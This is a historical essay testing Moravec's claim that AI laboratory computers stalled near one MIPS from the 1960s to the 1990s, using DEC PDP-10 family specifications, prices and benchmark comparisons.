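# Whether AI research computers stayed near one MIPS from the 1960s to the 1990s

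## Moravec's claim and the unit it is stated in

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, was a student at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (SAIL) in the 1970s and later worked at Carnegie Mellon University. In the late 1990s he argued that artificial intelligence (AI) had achieved so little in its first decades because the computers AI researchers used had stopped getting faster. By his account, programs in AI laboratories ran at roughly one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) from about 1960 to about 1990. Computers in general improved a hundred thousandfold over the same period.

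The machines had manuals, price lists and sometimes usage logs, so anyone can check Moravec's claim against these records. Whether it holds depends a good deal on what "available" means, and somewhat on what a MIPS is.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (*Journal of Evolution and Technology*), wrote that AI research had "marked time" for thirty of its first fifty years. General computer power had grown a hundred thousandfold, while the power available to AI programs "barely budged from 1 MIPS during those three decades." Moravec (1998), in *The big freeze*, the caption to a chart in his book *Robot*, wrote more specifically that the power available to "individual AI programs" stayed almost unchanged, at a level he rated below that of an insect.

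Moravec's claim is about the computing power available to a single program, not the field's total. If the number of machines rose while each stayed at 1 MIPS, the total must have grown a great deal. In the same caption, Moravec exempted computer chess, petroleum exploration and intelligence gathering from the claim, because their practitioners had access to much larger machines.

### The price of one machine

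Moravec's explanation concerns budgets. A dollar bought more computing every year, but laboratories also had fewer dollars for each computer, partly because funding fell and partly because more and more groups needed machines. He called this dilution, and held that it absorbed the gains. The speed of a laboratory's machine is a product of two numbers:

speed of one machine = price of the machine × speed per dollar

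If the price falls to a tenth while a dollar comes to buy ten times as much, the speed does not move.

His own figures, most of them from the 1998 paper, fit this form fairly well. That paper gives no price for the PDP-10, the standard AI computer of the 1970s, but *Power and Presence* (Moravec 1998), a web preview of a chapter of *Robot*, puts that decade's machines at $1,000,000. For the 1960s he wrote only of "a few million dollars" and "a good fraction of a MIPS", which are entered in the table as $3 million and half a MIPS. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) made all the PDP and VAX machines.

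| Period | Typical AI computer | Price | Speed (MIPS) | MIPS per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | $3,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1,000,000 | just under 1 | 0.001 |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 | 1 |

Moravec estimated that computers doubled in capacity every 18 months in the 1980s. At that rate, capacity doubles three and a third times in five years, an almost exactly tenfold increase. A laboratory that cut its spending per machine to a tenth every five years would therefore have bought the same speed each time.

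The "hundred thousandfold" seems to come from the same reckoning. Moravec had capacity doubling every two years before 1980, which gives ten doublings between 1960 and 1980, or a factor of about 1,000. The faster rate of the 1980s multiplies that by about 100, making 100,000. But the graph behind these rates plots MIPS per $1,000, so his sentence compares computing *per dollar* in general with computing *per machine* in AI. It does not mean that AI researchers' computers were a hundred thousand times slower than everybody else's, since by his own figure a cheap personal computer of 1990 also ran at 1 MIPS. The researchers lost the speed that a 1960s-size budget would have bought in 1990. At $1,000 per MIPS, $3 million would have bought 3,000 MIPS, if someone had sold such a machine.

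For speed to stay constant while computing power per dollar rose a hundred-thousandfold, the price of a machine had to fall by the same factor, but a fall from $3 million to $1,000 is only three-thousandfold. A laboratory that bought machines of average value at those prices would have ended up with about thirty times the speed. Part of that gap closes if AI laboratories began with better bargains than most buyers, and Moravec did call the PDP-1 and PDP-6 "thrifty". Part also closes if speed rose a little in the 1960s, from a fraction of a MIPS to a whole one. The result also depends on the choice of a low-end personal computer for 1990. Elsewhere in the same paper, Moravec wrote that widely available computers reached 10 MIPS at the end of the 1980s, and a laboratory with one of those had already left the plateau. The price explanation is sound, but it predicts only a rough levelling and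 leaves room for a tenfold drift.

Moravec also gave differing accounts of the computers that early AI researchers used. According to the 1998 paper, the pioneers of the 1950s had the largest computers of the day, but by the 1960s the laboratories were using medium-sized machines that cost a few million dollars and were "no longer supercomputers". According to *Power and Presence*, defence money gave AI access to $10,000,000 supercomputers in the mid-1960s. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) wrote that AI programs of the early 1960s ran on machines like those of the weapons physicists. Yet in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, a published exchange with the economist Hanson (1998), he wrote that AI "never had enough money to afford a supercomputer".

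If the starting price were $10 million, the price would have fallen ten-thousandfold and the unexplained rise would shrink from thirtyfold to tenfold. But that starting price would give less support to the claim of a plateau, because if AI programs really could use the fastest computers of the mid-1960s, the computing power available to them may have dropped before it levelled off.

### From the 1976 essay to the revival of 2026

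Moravec was writing about computer power two decades before he described a plateau in it. In the essay *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, dated 12 May, Moravec (1976) argued that the computers of the time had about a millionth of the human brain's power, and that this shortage was distorting the whole field.

He reached the million in two ways, one of them based on vision. A simple image operation, such as subtracting the local average from every point, took at least 10 seconds for a picture of 256 by 256 points on a PDP-10 with the KA10, the computer's earliest processor, even with tight hand-written machine code and no other users. A picture of a million points would take 160 seconds. He estimated that the human visual system performs 10,000 such million-point operations every second, so the PDP-10 was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. He then allowed a factor of ten because a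 program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture.

Moravec's other estimate counted changes of state. Forty billion neurons, each able to switch a thousand times a second, give 40 trillion bits per second. He calculated at most 10 million bits per second for the computer at a typical major AI centre. The ratio is at least four million rather than one million, but he was estimating only the order of magnitude. By 1998 he was using a different estimate, scaled up from the retina, which put the brain at 100 million MIPS.

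Moravec wrote in the essay that computers had improved tenfold every five years since the early days of AI, a faster rate than he later gave for the same years. He was therefore not describing a standstill. He complained that the field had started with so little computing power that even this improvement left it with embarrassingly sparse results, and that researchers had swept the problem under the rug. He thought the remedy was close. In quantity, $1,000 would buy a microprocessor and memory "somewhat less powerful than the KA-10", and he expected a million dollars to buy the equivalent of a million such machines within ten years. The $1,000 price is hard to reconcile with the 1998 paper, in which 1 MIPS did not cost that little until 1990. The discrepancy must be partly because he was pricing bulk parts for a 16-bit machine in 1976 and complete computers later.

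John McCarthy, who ran SAIL and was Moravec's adviser, replied within three weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (McCarthy, 1976), a file dated 29 May. He doubted Moravec's conclusions for two reasons. He thought current ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the present processing power, a thousand times more than the millionfold increase Moravec asked for. He also thought present computers, programmed well enough, could achieve human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, which McCarthy called "simply false". But he granted that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase.

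McCarthy also calculated from Moravec's own rates that processing a single million-point picture completely would take 160,000 seconds, about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. McCarthy concluded that if brute force could solve vision, Moravec could demonstrate it on one picture with the machine he had, or in a fifth of the time on the newer KL10. This is a good reply to the view that slow hardware made the research impossible, but a weaker one to the view that it made research slow, since a method that takes two days per picture allows very few experiments. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, remembered his adviser as holding that existing computers were sufficient and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing, but the 1976 note is less one-sided.

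The plateau appears in *Power and Presence* in a chart titled "The long stall". The caption attributes the falling price per machine to the great increase in the number of machines. In the book, the chart became "The big freeze", and Moravec added that funding had decreased.

Moravec repeated the claim several times, with small changes that affect what would count as a test of it. His *Scientific American* article, *Rise of the Robots* (1999), covers only the 1970s and 1980s, and only the computers "readily available to robotics researchers". In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* he wrote that prices fell at each transition while power per machine stayed about the same. His 2000 chart, captioned *AI's Sudden Boil*, again covers individual AI programs and the full thirty years. Moravec (2003) repeated the claim in *Communications of the ACM*. In 2004 he wrote that when he first worked on the problem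 in the early 1970s, the computers open to AI workers "had not budged from 1 MIPS" for 20 years, and would not for another 15. That moves the start back to the early or middle 1950s. The *Scientific American* version is the easiest to defend because it leaves out the 1960s, the decade in which his prices and his growth rates agree least.

Moravec's argument reached new readers at the turn of 2026. Samuel Albanie, a computer-vision researcher who now works on evaluating AI systems, published the essay *Reflections on 2025* on 30 December (Albanie, 2025). He titled its first part "The Compute Theory of Everything", traced the theory that progress in AI follows the supply of computation to Moravec's 1976 essay, and presented the big freeze as historical fact. In January, a blog post also titled *The compute theory of everything* (2026) shared an excerpt from Albanie's essay, with the objection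 that computing power is necessary but not sufficient.

Albanie offered no new evidence about the hardware, but he changed what the claim was about. He wrote that the computing power available to a "typical AI researcher" stayed flat, whereas Moravec's chart showed the power available to individual programs. These amounts were very different for a researcher who shared a computer with dozens of colleagues.

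### What a MIPS measures

In its plain sense, which engineers call *native* MIPS, the unit is how many million instructions a processor completes per second. Moravec described an instruction as something like adding two ten-digit numbers, but some computers have instructions that do less work than this and others have instructions that do far more.

The VAX-11/780, which DEC brought out in the late 1970s, shows how much this matters. The industry called it a 1-MIPS machine. In *A Characterization of Processor Performance in the VAX-11/780* (1984), the DEC engineers Emer and Clark measured what it actually executed. They attached a counting board that recorded every step of the processor's microcode, the small internal operations that make up each instruction, without slowing the machine. They ran it for about an hour on each of five workloads. Two came from DEC's own time-shared computers,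 which switched between many users' programs, with roughly 15 and 30 people logged in. The other three had 32 to 40 simulated users doing coursework, scientific computing or business transactions.

Across all five, the average instruction took 10.593 cycles of 200 nanoseconds each, or 2.1 microseconds, which gives 0.47 million instructions a second. Emer and Clark excluded idle time, so this is the rate of a busy processor. Instruction times varied widely. Excluding the time to decode an instruction and fetch its data, the simple instructions that made up 84 percent of the total needed little more than one cycle each, while the average decimal-arithmetic instruction needed about 101.

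The VAX's 1 MIPS label came from a comparison with an IBM computer. According to Antonio, a contributor to a mailing list about old computers, the VAX matched an IBM System/370 Model 158 on Dhrystone, a small standard test program, and the IBM machine ran about a million instructions a second. A mailing list is thin evidence, but Antonio cites an IBM document for the same history, and the explanation agrees with the measurements. A VAX instruction did about twice the work of an IBM one, so the VAX could match the IBM machine with half as many instructions.

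The VAX-11/780 was already the standard for comparing computers by the time anyone counted how many instructions it executed per second. According to *MIPS, MOPS, and Other FLOPS*, a supplement to a computer architecture textbook, people believed its 1-MIPS rating for four years before Emer's measurement, and it went on to become the dominant reference machine of the 1980s. A computer's rating in *VAX MIPS* is the time the VAX-11/780 takes to run a program divided by the time the computer takes to run the same program. Later VAXes that executed 3 million of their own instructions per second were therefore called 6-MIPS machines.

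This fixed one fault of the unit, but a rating still depended on the program used to measure it. Michael Slater pointed out in an editorial on benchmarking that ten VAX MIPS means ten times the speed of a VAX, without specifying on what program. Dhrystone became the usual choice, and manufacturers' tests could be worse. Henning (2021), in *How Many VAXes Fit in the Palms of Your Hands?*, went through a minicomputer maker's internal performance summary from 1985 and found fifty Fortran tests, two of which had finished in zero seconds because the compiler had detected that they computed nothing useful and removed the work.

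A processor's *peak* speed is the rate it could reach in principle with the most favourable instructions. Its delivered speed, the rate a real program gets, can be far lower. The textbook supplement gives an example from around 1990. Intel announced its i860 processor at 150 million operations a second, while a rival computer built on the R3000 chip had a peak of 33 million. Yet the R3000 machine was about 15 percent faster on the SPEC benchmarks, a set of real application programs.

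Anders Sandberg, another contributor to the 1998 peer commentary, wrote that MIPS is very sensitive to the benchmark and to the processor's design. He thought it probably works for similar programs on similar machines but may not be useful for very different systems. He accepted it only for order-of-magnitude estimates, for lack of a better unit. Moravec replied that he used MIPS as a convenient common notation and took his numbers for recent machines from benchmark suites. He counted one point on the Spec92 suite as 1 MIPS, one point on Spec95 as 40 MIPS and one point on the Apple Macintosh's MacBench as 0.66 MIPS. He said these suites usually agree to within a factor of two.

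That answer is reasonable for the 1990s, but it does not apply to the earlier plateau. No SPEC suite existed when laboratories bought PDP-6s and KA10s, and in 1976 Moravec had rated the KA10 by allowing one microsecond per instruction, which gives native MIPS. His 1 MIPS for the VAX is the conventional label, and his Spec92 conversion is on the same scale or close to it because, as Henning records, SPEC had set the VAX-11/780 at 1.0 in its first suite. The flat line in the chart therefore begins in native MIPS and ends in MIPS relative to the VAX. The two units differ by a factor of two on a VAX and by some other factor on other machines.

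MIPS ratings vary by about a factor of two in either direction, so a laboratory computer at 0.5 or 2 MIPS is not evidence against the plateau, but one that ran ordinary AI programs at 10 MIPS in 1975 would be.

### Four readings of "available"

Uncertainty about the unit makes the result uncertain by a factor of about two. The result can vary much more depending on what "available" means, and the accounts above use the word in at least four senses.

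*Whole-machine speed* is how fast a laboratory's usual computer ran when one program had the machine to itself. Moravec's list of typical machines, from the PDP-6 to the Sun-3, gives these speeds, and he used the phrase "power per machine" in 2000. His price arithmetic is relevant only to this reading of his claim.

A *researcher's share* is the part of a machine's speed that one user received during ordinary working hours. Albanie's typical researcher had such a share, as did the users Moravec described in 1976. Moravec estimated that the computer of a major AI centre processed at most 10 million bits per second, and that time-sharing cut this to about 1 million for each user. If that is right, a researcher's share rose about tenfold with a move from a shared PDP-10 to a Sun-3 of the same nominal speed. In his 1998 paper, Moravec mentioned that researchers revelled in having their own computers,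 but he did not count this as a gain in power.

*Fastest accessible machine* means the most powerful computer that any AI project of the time could use. In 1998 Hanson asked whether Moravec meant the median researcher's computer or the most powerful one that any researcher had. A single laboratory with a much faster machine is enough to end a plateau in the maximum, even if the typical machine stays the same.

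*Computation per project* is the total number of operations a project executes, or speed multiplied by running time and by the number of machines. McCarthy's point about the single picture depends on this quantity. A 1-MIPS computer executes 3.6 billion instructions in an hour. Thirty of them running for five weeks execute about 90 trillion, 25,000 times as many, although no machine is any faster. Moravec told Hanson that he had run learning programs on a few dozen workstations at a time, for weeks, over holiday periods, and that many others had done the same. He added that this was impractical as a routine way to control a robot, because the workstations' users began to complain about the slowdown.

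## How fast the labs' machines were, from the IBM 704 to the KL10

Whole-machine speed is the easiest of these quantities to check, because manufacturers published instruction times and processor prices. In Moravec's account, it was near 1 MIPS almost from the start. He credited the IBM 704, a common machine at the AI centres of the late 1950s, with "a good fraction of a MIPS", and used the same phrase for the PDP-1 and PDP-6 of the 1960s. The published times imply that the 704 was roughly ten times slower than that. They also show that DEC's line of AI machines became about seven times faster between 1964 and 1975, during the supposed freeze.

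### The machines of the first AI programs

In 1956, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw ran the Logic Theorist, one of the earliest AI programs, on the JOHNNIAC, a computer the RAND Corporation had built for its own use. The program proved theorems of propositional logic. Arthur Samuel's checkers program ran on the IBM 704. James Slagle's SAINT, which solved integrals from first-year calculus, ran in 1961 on an IBM 7090, a descendant of the 704 that used transistors instead of vacuum tubes. L. Peter Deutsch wrote an early version of Lisp for the PDP-1, a much smaller computer.

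McCallum's *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003* lists speeds and prices for computers from the Harvard Mark I onward. It omits the JOHNNIAC but includes the other three.

| Computer | Year | Add time (microseconds) | Additions per second | Knight's index (MIPS) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 704 | 1956 | 24 | 42,000 | 0.006 | $1,710,000 |
| IBM 7090 | 1959 | 12 (probably 4.4) | 83,000 (probably 230,000) | 0.067 | $2,310,000 |
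| PDP-1 | 1960 | 10 | 100,000 | 0.003 | $540,000 |

A 704 that did nothing but add ran at 0.04 MIPS, but real programs also multiplied and divided, which took longer. The PDP-1 added more than twice as fast, but it used 18-bit words while the 704 used 36-bit words, so it needed at least two additions to do the work of one 704 addition.

The 12-microsecond add time for the 7090 looks like a mistake. McCallum lists the machine's clock at 0.455 MHz, or 2.2 microseconds per cycle, so an addition would take more than five cycles. The 704 needed only two, though its cycles were much longer. If the 7090 also needed two, an addition took 4.4 microseconds, and the machine could do about 230,000 a second.

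The fifth column gives an index that Kenneth Knight published at RAND in 1966. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), an economist's study of computer performance since the nineteenth century, explains how Knight built it. He collected times for five kinds of operation, including addition, multiplication and logic, and weighted them by how often they occurred in real programs, among them 100 scientific problems for the 704 and 7090. His formula also raises the score for longer words and larger memories, and counts the time a machine spends on input and output. The index therefore measures usefulness more than instruction rate, and its absolute values are not comparable with the add times. Its ranking is still informative. Knight rated the 7090 ten times as powerful as the 704, and the PDP-1 half as powerful as the 704.

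The 704 did not have a good fraction of a MIPS by the figures in any column. This matters less because the plateau is supposed to begin only in 1960, and Moravec's own chart shows AI computers climbing from about 0.1 MIPS to 1 MIPS by that year. But they had not reached 1 MIPS by then either, since the 7090 ran at less than a quarter of a MIPS and the PDP-1 at a tenth, on short words. A group that began with a 7090 in 1960 and ended with a 1-MIPS workstation in the late 1980s gained a factor of four, and one that began with a PDP-1 gained ten or more. These gains are tiny next to the factor of a hundred thousand for computing in general, so Moravec's contrast between the two holds, although his starting level of 1 MIPS is too high.

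### From the PDP-6 to the KL10

Most American AI research of the next two decades ran on a single family of DEC computers. *The Evolution of the DECsystem 10* (Bell, Kotok and colleagues, 1978), a history by DEC staff including designers of the machines, gives an average instruction rate and a processor price for each generation. *Digital Equipment DECsystem-10* (Datapro, 1976), from a publisher of buyers' reports on computers, lists instruction times for the last three generations. The table combines the two sources.

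| | PDP-6 | KA10 | KI10 | KL10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shipped | June 1964 | September 1967 | May 1972 | June 1975 |
| Addition (microseconds) | – | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Multiplication (microseconds) | – | 9.8 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Jump (microseconds) | – | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Average speed (MIPS) | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 1.8 |
| Speed relative to the model before | – | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Processor price | $120,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |

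McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, who led the AI work at MIT, advised on the PDP-6. Its designers wanted it to execute Lisp directly, so they chose a 36-bit word, long enough to hold two addresses, and gave the machine good instructions for handling addresses.

The PDP-6 was limited by its memory. Its adder needed only about 100 nanoseconds on average, but the magnetic-core memories then coming into production took 2 microseconds for each reference. Adding a number from memory took two references, one to fetch the instruction and one to fetch the number. At 4 microseconds per instruction, the machine ran 0.25 million instructions a second, which is the average in Bell and colleagues' table. DEC had designed the memory connection to work with memory of any speed, and both MIT and Stanford bought memory from other companies in the mid-1960s, so one laboratory's PDP-6 could be somewhat faster than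 another's.

The KA10 used essentially the PDP-6's circuits in packaging that DEC could manufacture more easily. It was one and a half times as fast as the PDP-6 by Bell and colleagues' averages, and twice as fast according to Datapro's later report, *Digital Equipment DECsystem-10* (1978).

The KI10 used integrated circuits and fetched the next instruction while still executing the current one. Bell and colleagues wrote that it had 2.2 times the KA10's performance, though their table implies 1.9. Programs that used double-precision numbers, which take up two words, gained much more. Datapro listed a double-precision addition at 59.4 microseconds on the KA10, which did most of the work in software, and 7.6 on the KI10, which had hardware for it.

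The KL10 spent less time waiting for memory because it had a cache, a small fast memory of 2,048 words that held what the program had recently used. It filled the cache four words at a time. DEC estimated that the cache held the needed word about nine times in ten, which avoided most of the one-microsecond waits for main memory. The KL10 also used a type of circuit that was faster than its predecessors' but drew more power.

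MIT and Stanford both followed this sequence, with gaps. Budne (2022), in *DEC PDP-6 Serial numbers*, traced the two dozen or so PDP-6s that DEC sold. MIT's AI group had one and SAIL had another, while most of the other owners were physics departments, other university laboratories and time-sharing companies. MIT's AI group added a KA10 by 1969 and still ran it together with the PDP-6 in 1972. According to a draft paper by Alan Bawden, quoted in Brinkhoff's *PDP-6s at MIT* (2016), two other MIT groups, Dynamic Modeling and Mathlab, then acquired KA10s, and Mathlab later expanded to a KL10. The AI group's next machine was a KS10, a small and cheap late model of the PDP-10. SAIL went from a PDP-6 to a KA10 to a KL10 and never made a KI10 its main machine, while SUMEX-AIM, Stanford's facility for AI in medicine, ran on KI10s.

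Throughout the 1970s the MIT AI group had no machine of its own faster than a KA10, though a KL10 was running elsewhere at MIT. A machine's shipping date is only the earliest date a laboratory could have had one.

### Where the gains went

The move from IBM to DEC fits well with the price explanation, that falling prices per machine cancelled the gains in speed per dollar. A 7090 cost $2.3 million in McCallum's table. Bell and colleagues recalled that in 1964 DEC thought it had to price its computers between $20,000 and $300,000. McCallum's price of $540,000 for a PDP-1 is hard to reconcile with that range, unless it includes a lot of extra equipment. The PDP-6 executed about as many instructions per second as the 7090 could do additions. A laboratory that switched from using a 7090 to a PDP-6 therefore got about the same speed from a far cheaper machine, as Moravec described.

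Bell and colleagues wrote, with some surprise, that DEC had built every generation of the line that included the KL10 at essentially constant cost and had never considered selling the same performance for less. They attributed this to engineers who wanted to build something faster, salespeople who were used to one class of customer, and customers who wanted more performance. The price of the processor alone roughly doubled between 1964 and 1975, which they noted was roughly in line with inflation.

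Complete systems did not get cheaper either. McCallum lists $500,000 for a KA10 system, $750,000 for a KI10 and $900,000 for a KL10. In 1976 Datapro gave typical prices of $826,000 for a KI10 system and $969,500 for a KL10. Moravec's figure of $1,000,000 for an AI computer of the 1970s is about right for the KL10 but twice the listed price of the KA10, which laboratories were using when the decade began.

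Prices held steady, so better technology made the machines faster instead of cheaper. Speed rose from 0.25 to 1.8 MIPS, a factor of seven, or about 20 percent a year. Bell and colleagues put the annual growth in performance for the money at nearly 20 percent, which doubles speed per dollar in just under four years. Moravec estimated that in this period it doubled every two years for computers in general, so the DEC line was falling behind even as it got faster. Bell and colleagues also asked whether someone could have built a processor of PDP-6 speed in 1975 to sell for $10,000, and answered that DEC had already done so as a development project.

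This partly supports Moravec's claim. AI laboratories that stayed with DEC's large machines did fall behind what the best-value computers offered. But their computers still got faster, and his explanation for stagnant speeds, cheaper machines, did not apply to the computers they bought in these years.

### Two ratings that do not fit together

Moravec's figures show very little of this growth. In 1976 he put the KA10 at one microsecond per instruction, or 1 MIPS, and in 1998 he put the PDP-10s of the 1970s at "just under 1 MIPS". He rated SAIL's KL10 at 1.5 MIPS, which would make it only about one and a half times as fast as the KA10 it replaced.

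Nobody else who compared the two processors gave a figure close to that. In a historical timeline, Digital (1997), as DEC was then called, described the KL10 as twice as fast as the KI10 and four times as fast as the KA10. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*, McCarthy expected the KL10 to cut his estimated running time for Moravec's brute-force vision to a fifth. Bell and colleagues put the speedup at almost a factor of five for programs that used the basic instructions.

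| Basis of the comparison | KL10 speed as a multiple of KA10 speed |
|---|---|
| Digital's timeline | 4 |
| McCarthy's 1976 arithmetic | 5 |
| Bell and colleagues' average rates | 4.7 |
| Datapro 1976, addition | 3.7 |
| Datapro 1976, multiplication | 4.1 |
| Datapro 1976, floating-point addition | 2.9 |
| Datapro 1976, jump | 3.0 |
| Ratings by Lias (1980), listed by McCallum | 5.0 |
| Moravec's two ratings | about 1.5 |

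Several of these estimates come from DEC, so the table has fewer independent sources than rows. DEC employees wrote the timeline and the 1978 history, Datapro's instruction times must come from DEC's specifications, and McCarthy was probably repeating what DEC had told its customers to expect. Instruction times also leave out much of what slows a real program. Still, the lowest ratio in the table apart from Moravec's is 2.9, for a kind of arithmetic that most AI programs seldom used. A factor of four or five is by far the most likely.

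Then either the KA10 ran well below 1 MIPS or the KL10 ran well above 1.5. If the KA10 ran at 1 MIPS, the KL10 ran at 4 or 5, and if the KL10 ran at 1.5, the KA10 ran at 0.3 to 0.4.

The instruction times support the lower estimate of the KA10's speed. An addition took 2.6 microseconds, so the machine could do 385,000 a second, very close to Bell and colleagues' average of 0.38 MIPS. Even a program made up entirely of jumps, the fastest KA10 instruction in Datapro's list at 1.5 microseconds, would run at only 0.67 MIPS. The KL10's addition time of 0.7 microseconds gives 1.4 million additions a second, and Datapro's 1978 figure of 0.52 microseconds, for later versions of the processor, gives 1.9 million. Moravec's figure of 1.5 MIPS falls between those two.

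Comparison with the VAX supports the same conclusion. McCallum took several ratings from a 1980 source, Lias, which gave speeds in thousands of operations per second: 166 for the KA10, 497 for the KI10, 829 for the KL10, 831 for the VAX-11/780, and 829 for the IBM 370/158, the computer from which the VAX got its 1-MIPS label. Datapro had independently estimated in 1976 that the KL10 equalled a 370/158 on business work and beat it on scientific work. On this evidence, the KL10 was about a 1-MIPS machine in VAX terms and the KA10 about a fifth of one. McCallum's own rating for the KL10 is 1.47, close to Moravec's 1.5. It is higher because it rests on a different comparison, in which the KL10 was 79 times as fast as a small DEC computer called the LSI-11 and the VAX was 54 times as fast. Moravec's KL10 rating therefore holds up, but his KA10 rating is too high by a factor of about three, or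 five if the Lias figures are right.

How he came to it is less clear. One possible source is a formula from his own tables of computer speeds, in which he rated machines by the information they could produce per second. Nordhaus, who reused those tables, gives it as follows:

power = 0.05 × (6 + log₂ *M* + *w*) ÷ ((7*a* + *m*) ÷ 8)

Here *M* is the memory size and *w* the word length, both in bits, and *a* and *m* are the times for an addition and a multiplication. The denominator is the average time per operation for a program with seven additions to every multiplication. For a KA10 with its maximum memory of 262,144 words, log₂ *M* is about 23 and *w* is 36, so the bracket in the numerator comes to 65. Datapro's times of 2.6 microseconds for an addition and 9.8 for a multiplication give an average of 3.5. The result is 0.93 MIPS.

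The same calculation for a KL10 with the same memory gives 3.6, so the formula too makes it nearly four times as fast as the KA10. If Moravec got the KA10's rating this way and took the KL10's from some measured comparison, the two ratings are in different units. But the match at 0.93 may be a coincidence. A worked example in Nordhaus's paper disagrees with the formula by a factor of about thirty, which casts doubt on the formula's scale, though not on the ratio between two machines. Nordhaus also reported that Moravec's data had little documentation and some inaccuracies, and he checked it against original sources.

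There are more charitable explanations for the estimates of about 1 MIPS. The KA10 had sixteen fast registers, and a programmer could put a loop of up to fifteen instructions in them, where it ran without fetching each instruction from main memory. Moravec's 1976 estimate concerned tight, hand-written image-processing code, which benefits from this, and he may have seen it run at a microsecond per instruction. That speed would not have been typical of a large Lisp program. If "PDP-10" in 1998 meant the whole family, "just under 1 MIPS" reasonably describes the KI10, at 0.72 MIPS, or a rough average between the oldest and newest models.

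Any one unit, applied to both machines, makes the KL10 several times faster than the KA10, so none of these explanations shows that speeds stayed flat. An addition took 24 microseconds on the 704, probably 4.4 on the 7090, 2.6 on the KA10 and 0.7 on the KL10. Addition therefore became 34 times faster in the roughly twenty years from the first AI machines to the KL10, and about six times faster from the 7090 to the KL10. The price figures in Moravec's own papers allow for a rise in speed of about tenfold over the whole period, and much of that rise seems to have taken place before 1976.

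On the VAX scale, speeds did stay flat for a period beginning with the KL10. Its successor in many laboratories was the VAX-11/780, which was no faster and, by McCallum's comparison, a third slower. A researcher who moved from a KL10 to a VAX around 1980 and then to a 1-MIPS workstation would have seen no increase in speed, though perhaps a large increase in the share of the machine available to them. Someone who started on a PDP-6 in 1966 would have seen machines get considerably faster before the KL10.

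### How SAIL came by its KL10

SAIL had tried to get a much faster machine by designing its own. The Computer History Wiki's *Super Foonly* describes its project to build a processor that would run PDP-10 programs ten times as fast as the KA10. The designers completed their work and expected the processor to meet that goal. But the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the US Defense Department agency that paid for much of the AI research of the time, cut the funding before they built the machine.

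In the mailing-list discussion *Foonlies*, Brinkhoff (2018) repeated a summary that dates the design to 1968–71 and gives it 10,000 integrated circuits and a speed of 3 MIPS. It is unclear where that summary came from. But if 3 MIPS was ten times the KA10's speed, the KA10 ran at 0.3 MIPS, which is another sign that Moravec's figure was too high. Three MIPS in the early 1970s would also have put SAIL well above the plateau, ahead of anything DEC sold in this line for the rest of the decade.

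DEC used SAIL's Super Foonly design for the KL10. Bell and colleagues credited four people at SAIL, Dave Poole, Phil Petit, John Holloway and Jack Wright, with the KL10's organisation and much of the groundwork for it. DEC simplified the design and chose a faster type of circuit, which switched in 3 nanoseconds rather than 7. It also drew the entire KL10 with SUDS, SAIL's program for drawing circuit diagrams. Bell and colleagues thought the design would have taken significantly more time and money without it. The Super Foonly's designers were apparently less pleased with the outcome, as Brinkhoff quotes a recollection that DEC "lobotomized" their design to make the KL10. A new company named Foonly later built one updated version, the F-1, with money from Triple-I, and the machine rendered scenes for the film *TRON*.

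DEC gave SAIL a KL10 because the laboratory had contributed to the design. Moravec called the machine a gift, while the Computer History Wiki's *Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory* calls it a trade. A system cost between $600,000 and $1.2 million, according to the Computer History Wiki's *KL10*. The largest jump in speed in the laboratory's history did not come out of its computer budget, so Moravec's equation of price and speed per dollar does not account for it.

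The gift came in 1976, although Moravec dated it to the late 1970s. According to the wiki, a KL10 became SAIL's main computer in 1976. DEC's publicity photographs, which the Computer History Museum catalogues as *PDP-10 testing* (1976), show McCarthy and his colleague Les Earnest using the machine, along with the laboratory's robot arm and its robot vehicle, the Stanford Cart. Moravec was still timing picture operations on the KA10 on 12 May of that year, and on 29 May McCarthy wrote of what the running time "should" come down to with the KL10. The new machine had probably not yet arrived, or had not yet taken over the laboratory's work, so the changeover most likely happened in the second half of the year.

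Within months of complaining about the KA10's lack of power, Moravec had the use of the KL10, which was four or five times as fast. He worked on the Stanford Cart, and the Online Archive of California's *Guide to the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory Records* lists a 1979 film of the Cart sending its camera images to the KL10, which worked out the three-dimensional layout of the scene.

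After that, SAIL's main computer barely changed. The laboratory upgraded the processor once, in 1983, to a version with more address space and a 58 MHz clock, up from 50 MHz. MIT shut down its KL10, one of the first that DEC made, in 1988. SAIL kept its machine until 1991. By then the insulation behind the circuit boards was failing, and the staff were using toothpicks to hold the wires apart.

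## What one researcher got from a time-shared PDP-10

SAIL's KL10 executed between one and two million instructions a second, but a single researcher got far less than that on a weekday afternoon because AI laboratories time-shared their PDP-10s. The operating system ran each user's program in turn for a fraction of a second. Everyone at a terminal seemed to have the computer to themselves as long as the turns came quickly, but they noticed the delay when too many people needed it to calculate at once.

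Only programs with something to compute take a turn. A program waiting for its user to type, or for a disk to deliver a file, uses almost no processor time. The number of people logged in is therefore a poor guide to each person's share, so operators watched the load average, which is the average number of programs running or ready to run. *TENEX Load Averages for July 1973*, a memo circulated on the ARPANET as RFC 546, explains that at a load of 10 one would expect one program to be running and nine to be waiting for a turn. Load also differs from how busy the processor is. SUMEX pointed out in 1975 that a single long calculation can keep a processor 100 percent busy at a load of only 1, and the person running it then has the whole machine.

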